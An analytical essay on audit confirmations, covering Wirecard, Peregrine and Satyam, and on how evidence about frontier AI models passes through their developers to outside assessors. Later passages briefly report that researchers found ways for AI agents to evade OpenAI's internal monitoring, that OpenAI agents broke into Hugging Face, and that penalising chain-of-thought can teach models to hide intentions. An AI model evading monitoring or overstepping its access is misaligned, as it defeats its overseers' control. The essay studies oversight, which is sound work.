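For years, a procedural question held up much of the litigation. German law allows one court to use a model case to decide issues common to many investors' lawsuits. On 28 February 2025, the Bavarian court handling the Wirecard model case ruled that claims against an auditor for breaches of duty in a statutory audit did not belong in it. The decision, BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), applied the version of the law in force until July 2024.

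The Federal Court of Justice took the same view. It ruled that a lower court should not have suspended a bank's lawsuit against EY to wait for the model case, according to a note by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026). In October 2026, the Federal Court upheld the Bavarian decision (Abendzeitung, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). Thousands of investors are affected (Schebitz, *Wirecard*, 2026).

The October ruling decided where investors must bring their claims but left open whether EY owes them anything. It disappointed investors who had hoped for a single answer binding on everyone. But some of their lawyers welcomed it and plan to resume lawsuits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

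Munich prosecutors also opened criminal investigations into current and former EY partners, after Apas told them in late 2020 that it had found evidence of potentially criminal conduct. The prosecutors told the FT in 2024 that the investigations were continuing. Apas had described its early view as preliminary, and it later failed to establish intent. That may make convictions less likely, but it does not bind the prosecutors or the courts.

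Wirecard managers have been on trial since December 2022. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the TPA business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek diverted its profits without his knowledge. On 14 September 2026, Födisch said the court had found no indications that the TPA business existed. He called Braun's theory speculation and said there was no evidence of the alleged embezzlement, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

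These remarks also matter for the auditors' defence. If Braun were right, EY would have been auditing a real business whose profits someone was stealing, and many of its documents could have been genuine. If the business never existed, EY spent years accepting revenue that came from no real sales, and almost any check that reached a real merchant or bank could have exposed the problem.

Födisch also warned the three defendants that, if the court convicts them, it could confiscate gains of nearly €39 million from Braun, more than €6 million from Bellenhaus and over €600,000 from the former head of accounting. Braun has been in custody since July 2020. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to the news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026).

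## How much does a confirmation prove if the audited company can reach the channel?

A confirmation proves very little if the company can reach the channel. It is useful because a company whose money is missing should struggle to get one. If the company can write, divert or dictate the reply, the auditor receives much the same letter whether or not the money exists. The rest of this section uses assumed numbers to illustrate how much value the letter loses, and describes two more frauds where this happened, at the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group and the Indian IT company Satyam.

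### One letter in numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose 10,000 companies each report a large bank balance, and 100 of them have invented it. Before any confirmation letter arrives, the auditor of one of these companies faces a 1% chance that the balance is invented.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 audited companies are missing the money they report and can forge the bank's reply. If the money is real, the auditor receives a clean letter 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, a clerk overlooks an account or misreads a date. If the money is missing, the auditor still receives a clean letter 95% of the time, and the forger makes a mistake in the other 5%. So 9,702 of the 9,900 honest companies produce a clean letter, and so do 95 of the 100 dishonest ones. Since 95 of these 9,797 letters are forged, a clean letter lowers the risk that the money is missing from 1% to about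 0.97%.

Suppose instead that the reply comes from an independent bank that the company can't reach, and that this bank would wrongly confirm missing money 2% of the time. Only two of the dishonest companies get a clean letter, and the risk falls to 2 in 9,704, or about 0.02%, even though the letter could be worded exactly as before.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. The odds that the money is missing, after a clean letter, are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

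P(clean letter if the money is missing) ÷ P(clean letter if the money is real)

If the bank replies independently, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 1/49. If the company can forge the reply, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or nearly 1, so multiplying by it barely changes the odds. The starting risk of 1% is a guess, but neither ratio depends on it.

A denial from the independent bank is much more informative. The bank would send one for 98 of the 100 dishonest companies and, through clerical error, for 198 of the honest ones. The risk is then 98 in 296, or only about 33%, because honest companies are so common in this example that their banks' mistakes outnumber the frauds. But no auditor could sign accounts with a one-in-three chance that the cash is missing, and a second enquiry to the bank would usually show whether the denial was a mistake.

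Now suppose the company learns of the denial, and a clean letter then arrives through a channel the company controls. Multiplying the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.98 lowers the risk from 33% to 32%. EY was in roughly this position in March 2016, when Citadelle first denied holding Wirecard's money and then confirmed it. Citadelle was not an independent bank, so the 33% doesn't apply, but its retraction of the denial deserved just as little weight.

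More letters through the same channel hardly help. If the forger has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake on each letter, ten clean letters lower the original 1% risk to about 0.7%. Even that overstates the benefit, because someone who can forge one letter can normally forge the next nine. If the forger either succeeds every time or fails every time, ten clean letters raise the risk slightly, to about 1.2%. This is because an honest bank with a 2% error rate has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in ten letters, so the forger is a little more likely than the bank to produce ten clean ones.

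Auditors rarely know whether the company can reach the channel. Suppose there is a one-in-fifty chance that a company with missing money also controls the reply. The risk left after a clean letter is then about 0.04%, double what it would be if the channel were certainly independent. If the chance is one in five, the remaining risk is about 0.2%, ten times that of an independent channel, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the company controls the reply. The relevant figure is the chance among companies that have invented a balance, because those companies have to deal with the confirmation somehow. Auditors may set it too low if they think of companies in general, few of which tamper with the post.

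### Three ways a channel fails

In the most familiar failure, someone at the company intercepts the auditor's request and answers it, or intercepts the bank's reply and alters it. In the simplest version, no request or reply is sent, and the company just hands the auditor a letter, as Parmalat's administrator alleged the company had done with the Bank of America forgery. Auditors usually deal with this by posting their own requests and accepting only direct replies.

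Collusion is different because the request reaches the right party, who then lies, as Citadelle's director did for Wirecard. The auditor needs either a second source whose records the liar doesn't control, such as the bank behind a trustee, or a test that requires the money to move.

An auditor can also write to the wrong contact, such as a mailbox that the company controls. The file then contains a request the auditor sent and a reply the auditor received directly, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. To avoid this, the auditor needs to find the contact independently of the company. This also applies to people the auditor meets in person, such as the bank staff in Manila.

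If the auditor mails the confirmation request directly, the company can't intercept it, but direct mailing can't establish that the address is the bank's or that whoever opens the letter will tell the truth.

### Peregrine: a letter posted to the forger

Futures brokers must keep their customers' money in separate accounts. Russell Wasendorf, Peregrine's founder and sole owner, stole from one of these accounts for about 20 years. He pleaded guilty, and in January 2013 a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $215 million in restitution, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013), which regulates American futures markets.

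In the regulator's civil case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013) compared what Peregrine's records showed for the account, at a branch of U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa, with what it actually held:

| Date | Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2010 | about $207 million | less than $10 million |
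| 30 March 2011 | about $218 million | less than $10 million |
| 9 July 2012 | about $225 million | about $5 million |

Neither Peregrine nor Wasendorf contested that case, but the findings fit his guilty plea, in which he admitted forging bank statements and balance confirmations.

Wasendorf's forgery depended on a false postal address. He had the bank's statements delivered to him alone. According to farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois, he altered the figures with a scanner and Photoshop and replaced the bank's return address with PO Box 706 in Cedar Falls, which he had rented. A slide by Fox (2012), whose company ran the electronic confirmation service that Peregrine's regulator later used, shows the bank's full legal name above the box number. Anyone who copied the address from one of these statements would have written to Wasendorf.

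Peregrine's outside auditor, a sole practitioner named Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, posted her request herself, but Peregrine's accounting staff had written it, chosen the recipient and given her the envelope. The request went to the post office box, and Wasendorf signed the reply in the name of a bank employee. The CFTC found that he had deceived her, but also that she lacked the expertise for the audit and had missed his exclusive control over the account. It permanently barred her from practising before the agency.

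The accounting staff may have been deceived too. Wasendorf admitted giving them forged statements, so they could have copied the false address without knowing it. In that case, an auditor who checked the address with them would have been given the same post office box in good faith. Auditors therefore have good reason to look outside the company for the bank's contact details, even when its staff seem honest.

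### The true balance arrives, and nobody acts

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, also audited Peregrine and received the true balance in May 2011. The details are allegations from the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against U.S. Bank. The NFA's form gave Wasendorf's post office box as the address of the bank's branch, but it somehow reached a bank employee, who filled in a balance of $7.1 million and returned the form to the NFA.

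She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent his version to the NFA.

The NFA now had two replies that differed by a factor of about 30. It later hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group, to review its audits. Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a trade blog post, reports the findings. A junior auditor accepted the "corrected" form without question and assumed a supervisor would deal with it. The supervisor didn't compare the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents. Of the 23 NFA staff who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012, 18 had come straight from college, and auditors said the working environment discouraged junior staff from asking questions.

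The consultants also concluded that the NFA's audits were competent overall and that Wasendorf's forgeries were convincing. A convincing forgery is a fair excuse for believing a false bank statement, but a weaker one once the bank's own figure has arrived. A bank might correct a mistake of this size, but the correction would also be in its records, and the NFA could have checked by calling the bank on a number that Peregrine hadn't supplied.

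A bank can be a good confirming party without being vigilant or particularly scrupulous, as long as it reports its own records accurately. The CFTC alleges that U.S. Bank's computer system carried a note, made at Wasendorf's request, not to confirm any balances on the account. The employee had also reviewed a 2004 Peregrine financial statement that put the account at about $90 million, although it never held more than $54 million. The bank valued Wasendorf's business and apparently raised no alarm. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay $18 Million* (2015) records that the bank agreed in February 2015 to a court order to pay that sum to Peregrine's customers. Yet the employee wrote down the right number when the NFA's form reached her.

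In 2012 the NFA started using electronic confirmation, which bypassed the post office box. Wasendorf resisted, but the NFA eventually forced him to allow it, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*. In the July audit, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million in the account, which actually held about $5.1 million. On 9 July Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a note admitting the fraud.

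His resistance was itself evidence. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 1 in 20 honest companies would object to a new way of checking their bank balances, perhaps because of cost or irritation, while 12 in 20 dishonest companies would object. An objection alone would then raise the probability that a company is dishonest from 1% to about 11%.

The NFA's chairman, Chris Hehmeyer, said that its auditors uncovered the fraud by insisting on Wasendorf's authorisation. Attain Alternatives gives them less credit, arguing that the NFA adopted the electronic method because banks forced it to. It quotes the consultants' finding that Bank of America, whose letterhead Parmalat had forged, stopped accepting paper confirmations after 2008. Both accounts can be true. The NFA did press Wasendorf in 2012, but it could have exposed him in 2011 by following up a document it already had.

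### Satyam: the company carries the letters

Satyam's auditors made a simpler mistake. The company's chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, admitted in early 2009 that its accounts were false. In its complaint against Satyam, the SEC alleged that managers had created more than 6,000 false invoices and that employees had forged bank statements to show that customers had paid those invoices. The invented cash exceeded $1 billion, half the company's total assets.

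Satyam's auditors belonged to PW India, a group of firms affiliated with PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In April 2011 the PCAOB (2011) found that two of these firms had relied on Satyam's management to send the confirmation requests to the banks and return the replies. This violated American auditing standards and the firms' own audit plan. The SEC (2011) found that staff across PW India routinely let the companies they audited control the cash confirmations. The two regulators imposed $7.5 million in penalties. The PW India firms settled with the PCAOB without admitting or denying its findings. *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India* (Governance Now, 2011) reports the firms' reply that neither regulator had found intentional wrongdoing.

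Direct mailing might well have been enough here. There is no sign in the American findings that anyone at the banks was helping Satyam, and some banks told the auditors the truth without being asked. A *New York Times* report republished by TaxGuru, an Indian tax site, gives two of these replies:

| Bank | Date of balance | Satyam's figure | Bank's direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | 31 March 2007 | $108.6 million | $11.2 million |
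| Citibank | a year later | $152.9 million | $330,172 |

The auditors didn't follow up either discrepancy. In the earlier example, one denial from an independent bank raised the risk to 33%. A second denial from a different bank would raise it to 96% if the two banks' clerical errors were unrelated. The letters Satyam's management supplied should have barely changed that figure.

During the 2008 audit, a partner from another PwC firm also warned the PW India team that its procedure for confirming cash appeared substantially deficient. The SEC said that acting on the warning could have exposed the fraud that summer, months before Raju confessed. At the end of September 2008, Satyam had $66 million in cash.

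At Wirecard, Peregrine and Satyam, a truthful reply reached the auditors well before the collapse. The companies' control over the channel was incomplete, as one might expect when it depends on several people remembering what to say or on no honest clerk answering a letter. In each case, the auditors accepted the company's version over the reply that contradicted it. Better control of the post would not have prevented this. An audit firm could make it harder for auditors to dismiss such a reply by requiring someone outside the audit team to resolve any contradiction, using evidence the company has not handled.

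### How often do confirmations catch a fraud?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much a confirmation proves. Researchers can count only the frauds that came to light, which leaves out those that confirmations missed and nobody later discovered, and those that managers never attempted because they expected the auditor to write to the bank.

Most of the measured evidence on confirmations concerns money that customers owe, which American auditors have had to confirm since 1939, after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2008) concludes that these confirmations can be effective evidence that a debt exists, but it also describes low response rates and mistakes by the people who reply. Those people are better at spotting errors in one direction than in the other. A customer has more reason to object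 to a bill that is too high than to one that is too low.

Auditors seem to overrate confirmations. Practising auditors surveyed in Armitage's *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness* put the detection rate 20 to 40 percentage points above the rates found in experiments and field studies. Suppose an auditor believes that a confirmation catches 90% of false balances when it actually catches 60%. Starting from the same 1% risk and 98% rate of clean letters for real money, the auditor would think a clean letter had lowered the risk to about 0.1%, when the risk was still about 0.4%. These percentages are illustrative, and a bank looking up a balance is probably more accurate than a customer's accounts department checking an invoice. The error is still worrying, because an auditor who overrates the letter will see less need for other evidence.

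Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010), in *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*, studied SEC enforcement cases, which are closer to the frauds described here. In some, auditors might have detected the fraud if they had confirmed large cash balances or securities. In others, management had asked them not to confirm particular accounts. The study also found collusion with customers and suppliers, and auditors who failed to check where a reply had come from.

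These SEC cases show that the weaknesses at Parmalat and Wirecard were already known. The 2010 study appeared five years before the accounts in which Wirecard first reported its escrow balances. The cases can't show how often confirmations fail, because the SEC doesn't bring a case when a confirmation works.

### What an electronic platform adds

The Journal of Accountancy reported that 60% of the 50 largest American banks had adopted secure electronic confirmations, in which a platform carries the request and the reply, by December 2007. The PCAOB, arguing for its new confirmation standard in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023), reports that many American banks, and a growing number elsewhere, now answer auditors only through an intermediary.

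This makes interception much harder, because the company no longer handles the letters. It can also keep the auditor from writing to a false contact. Wasendorf could put a false address on a bank statement, but he could not easily add a false U.S. Bank to a platform that had already connected the real one.

The second benefit depends on how well the platform has checked that each institution is the bank it claims to be, and that the person answering has access to the records and authority to report them. An auditor who relies on the platform has delegated this check. This is probably better than a sole practitioner looking up an address, since the platform can do the work once for thousands of audits. But one mistake by the platform would affect every auditor who uses that contact.

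In a service organisation controls (SOC) report, an independent accountant examines the intermediary's controls. According to the SEC's notice, some auditors use these reports to judge whether the controls over sending and receiving confirmations are well designed and work. Even if they are, the answer delivered can still be false. Other electronic methods need more care. The PCAOB's inspectors found that some auditors had not considered checking where electronic replies came from. An e-mail address that resembles a bank's can deceive an auditor in the same way as Wasendorf's post office box.

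In the earlier example, suppose a platform reduces the chance that a dishonest company controls the reply from one in five to one in fifty. The risk remaining after a clean letter would fall from about 0.2% to 0.04%. The improvement is large, but the company could still control the reply in ways a platform can't prevent, such as through a bank employee who has a genuine login and is willing to lie.

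A platform also leaves the company some influence over whether the auditor gets an answer. Wasendorf had to authorise the enquiry, and his refusal delayed it until the NFA forced him to agree. The auditor must also ask the right institution. If Citadelle had joined a secure platform as a trustee, its director could have used it to send EY false figures for Wirecard's money.

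## Which evidence about AI systems passes through the developer, and how far does the comparison hold?

Nearly all evidence about AI systems passes through the developer. Outsiders can test a released model directly, but the developer supplies the unreleased models, internal test results, training records and logs, and usually decides who may see them. EY was in a similar position at Wirecard, where managers chose the trustee and supplied the wording of his letters. The comparison is weaker in two ways. There is no equivalent of a bank holding a second copy of the developer's records, and a model's behaviour has no single correct figure to check, as an account balance does.

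### What an outside assessment examines

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make claims about what their models can do, how well the safeguards work and how the company controls its own use of the models. An outside assessor examines whether the evidence supports those claims. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the information an auditor could need into four groups: governance documents; internal reports and system designs; operational material, such as incident records and interviews; and technical material, such as logs and code. They found that outside assurance mostly covers particular capabilities and safeguards, and saw little sign that it extends to how a company governs itself.

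In September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a typical assessment of the ability of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the developer Anthropic, to do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic about its models, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also drew on its own earlier research and ran a few tests, for which Anthropic gave it ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it.

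The table shows the usual evidence channel for each kind of evidence. Arrangements differ between companies and from one assessment to the next.

| Evidence | Who creates it | Who selects it | Who carries it | What outsiders could check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model offered for testing | Developer | Developer picks the version and settings | Developer's own interface | The released model, once it is public |
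| Evaluation results | Developer's staff, or the assessor | Whoever designs the tests; the developer decides which of its own to share | Developer, unless the assessor runs the tests | Repeat tests on a released model |
| Training and compute records | Developer's systems, and a cloud provider's if it rents chips | Developer | Developer | Chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use |
| Monitoring logs | Developer's software | Developer decides what to record, keep and share | Developer | Logs of outside services that the model contacted |
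| Incident records | Staff who notice a problem | Developer decides what counts as an incident | Developer | Users, victims and other companies |
| Staff interviews | Employees | Developer grants access; sometimes the assessor picks the person | Employee, directly to the assessor | Former staff, whistleblowers |

### The model offered for testing

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta second in the ranking. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd when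 the site added it.

The votes were genuine and nobody tampered with the count, but they were weak evidence about the released model because Meta had entered a different one. Using them to judge the released model is like confirming the balance in one bank account and treating it as proof of the balance in another. The discrepancy came out within days because anyone could download and try the released model.

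A developer can also enter many versions of a model and advertise the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 15 points above the versions' true level. A reader who saw only that score would overestimate the model, even if every score was reported accurately.

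Outsiders usually can't make the comparison that exposed the difference in Llama 4 when a model is unreleased, but an assessor can ask the developer whether the version provided is representative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" on which Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm a series of assumptions, including that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally, and that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. Such a checklist makes it harder for a developer to leave something out by accident, and a false answer would be a definite lie instead of an omission, but the assessor still has to rely on the developer's word.

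### Evaluation results

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers run most of them on their own models. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways an assessor can confirm these results.

The assessor can rerun the tests, which may reveal mistakes in the original run or show that a score changes when the questions are slightly reworded. The assessor can also review the method, for example by asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge. The assessor can then check how the developer argues from the results to its conclusion about safety, looking for weak inferences and for contrary findings that the developer has dismissed.

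The paper acknowledges three limits. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get. A review of the method can't detect errors that arise only when someone runs the test. Documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in use. The paper treats confirmation separately from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods.

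All three ways of confirming a result begin with material from the developer. The Forum also recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This caution is reasonable because each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But someone has to decide what information is necessary, and in a financial audit the auditor decides this rather than the company.

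### Training and compute records

Training records can show how much computing power a developer used, which data it trained a model on and what behaviour it rewarded. In the 2025 review, METR asked how Anthropic had estimated the growth in "effective compute" between models. This measure counts better algorithms as the extra computation that would have had the same effect. Anthropic explained its method and later sent more detail, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

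Records held by chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies can show roughly how much computing a developer was able to do, but much less about what it did. A developer could train a new model, test an old one or serve customers with the same chips, and the electricity bill might look much the same.

METR had more success with a question about training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for writing such thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its own report.

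After Citadelle's denial, EY had also taken its doubt back to its client, and Wirecard explained it away. Anthropic looked again and made a correction that weakened its own case, which makes the correction more believable. METR still depended on Anthropic to find the error, and it had no separate record to check whether the second answer was complete.

### Monitoring logs and incident records

Developers use software to monitor their AI agents. The logs are the best record of what happened inside the company, but they contain only what someone set the software to capture. In October 2026 METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which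 models learn by trial and error. A genuine log from that period could therefore have missed misconduct in those runs.

Incident records also depend on somebody noticing an event and deciding that it is worth recording, so a company that hardly looks will find few incidents. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models were safe, partly on the grounds that it had found no concerning incidents of various kinds. METR recommended putting more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, to make the argument more convincing.

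Some incidents leave evidence outside the developer. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face could examine its own systems. Misconduct that stays inside the developer leaves no such record.

### Staff interviews

An employee can tell an assessor things that appear in no document, without the answer passing through management. In the 2025 review, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, a sensible precaution because people who have read the official answers may repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could privately contact them or other employees. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee knows only part of what a company does.

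Surveys reach more people, though the developer often writes the questions and counts the replies. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative. METR also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion of very low risk based on the report's evidence alone.

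METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR had run its own evaluations, and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. A developer would find it hard to fake this lack of reports, since many thousands of outsiders were using the model.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR went much further into a developer's records in its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR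 controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was a score that combines results from many benchmarks:

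| Analysis of benchmark scores | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

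Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

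METR could still publish its main conclusions, its benchmark analysis and its reasons for doubt. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a finding depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

Redaction alone doesn't make this like Wirecard, because financial auditors don't publish their working papers either. Investors accept an audit opinion without seeing the bank's letter, partly because a regulator can inspect the auditor's files and punish bad work, as Apas did with EY. METR has no equivalent regulator, so the public has less reason to trust its judgement, however good that judgement is.

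Outsiders can test the benchmark trend against released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that those models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models, which came from Anthropic, make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

METR's access to private documents also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been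 more informative.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the public version would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

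Anthropic had agreed that METR would examine how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been ordinary, such as lack of time, but a financial auditor would have to treat such a withdrawal like a refusal to allow a bank confirmation.

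### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave, but it lets providers do much of this work themselves. Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

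The code leaves more to the company on the wider question of whether it manages its risks properly. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the code places no direct duty on an outside assurance provider. The developer must assign responsibility for assessing its risk processes and report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer can't lawfully withdraw if it dislikes the questions. But the developer would still provide the access, so the Commission would have to establish that it had received the right model.

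California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the Act doesn't require them to hire any. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects certain employees who report dangers. Protecting these employees may do more than the disclosure rules to bring out evidence that managers don't control.

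New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require an independent audit.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and observed that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account. A developer may then write the standard and also supply most of the evidence that it has complied. A company's managers also prepare its accounts, but they have to follow accounting rules written by others.

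### Where the comparison holds

Like Wirecard and Satyam, an AI developer can influence what evidence reaches the people checking it. It decides whom to admit, what to show them, and often which employee answers their questions. KPMG had to take Wirecard's word that the old trustee refused to meet. An assessor who asks a developer for its most worrying incidents and is told there were none is in much the same position.

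Companies pay their financial auditors, and some developers pay outside testers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access and free use of their models. An assessor that specialises in unreleased models needs access to do its job, so a developer can put pressure on it even without paying it.

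METR has been unusually open about this pressure. It assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company could withdraw from the assessment without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. If one had withdrawn after an embarrassing finding, readers might never have known. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said it made these choices partly because it needed good relations with the companies.

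One improvement was that the companies could not veto the final report, which some had been able to do in METR's earlier work. Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving METR researchers the kind of access to internal systems that employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). An assessor who can browse the records doesn't have to rely on the company's selection. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

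### Where the comparison breaks down

OCBC's own records could have disproved Wirecard's balances, but no outside institution keeps a matching record of an AI developer's test results or logs. For this evidence, the developer is more like a company that is its own bank, and an assessor has no third party to ask for confirmation. The comparison with bank confirmations therefore makes the assessor's job sound easier than it is.

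Released models are an exception. Here AI assessors are better off than auditors, because anyone can query a public model, while nobody outside OCBC could look into Citadelle's account. If the developer has published the weights, an assessor doesn't need its cooperation. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way.

A bank balance on a given date also has one correct value, whereas a model may answer the same question differently each time. Its score depends on the wording of the questions, the tools it can use and how much computation the tester allows. Two honest testers can easily disagree, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of deception than it is for a bank balance. If 30% of honest results and 98% of falsified ones fail when an outsider repeats the test, a failed repeat raises a 1% risk of falsification to only about 3%. In the earlier example, a denial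 from an independent bank raised the same starting risk to 33%.

Exact rules for confirming bank balances are hard to apply to AI systems. An auditor can insist that a company's books match the bank's records to the cent, apart from differences that someone can explain. An AI assessor has to decide in advance how much disagreement between results is normal, and if the margin is generous, a dishonest developer could pass off false results as normal variation.

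The conduct also differs. None of these AI cases shows forgery, and it would be unfair to equate any of them with inventing €1.9 billion. Meta disclosed that it had entered an experimental version, Anthropic corrected its answer about training, and the single miscounted survey response looks like carelessness. Anthropic made its redactions openly and had a plausible commercial reason for them.

The difference also affects which safeguards would help. Forgery creates a false document, which a genuine record can contradict, and at Wirecard it took accomplices who had to give consistent accounts. Selective disclosure requires neither a false document nor accomplices. A developer can mislead with true statements by leaving out the least favourable results, and checking that each document is authentic would not reveal the omission. The assessor has to find out what else exists, for instance by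 asking for every test the developer ran, including those it did not report.

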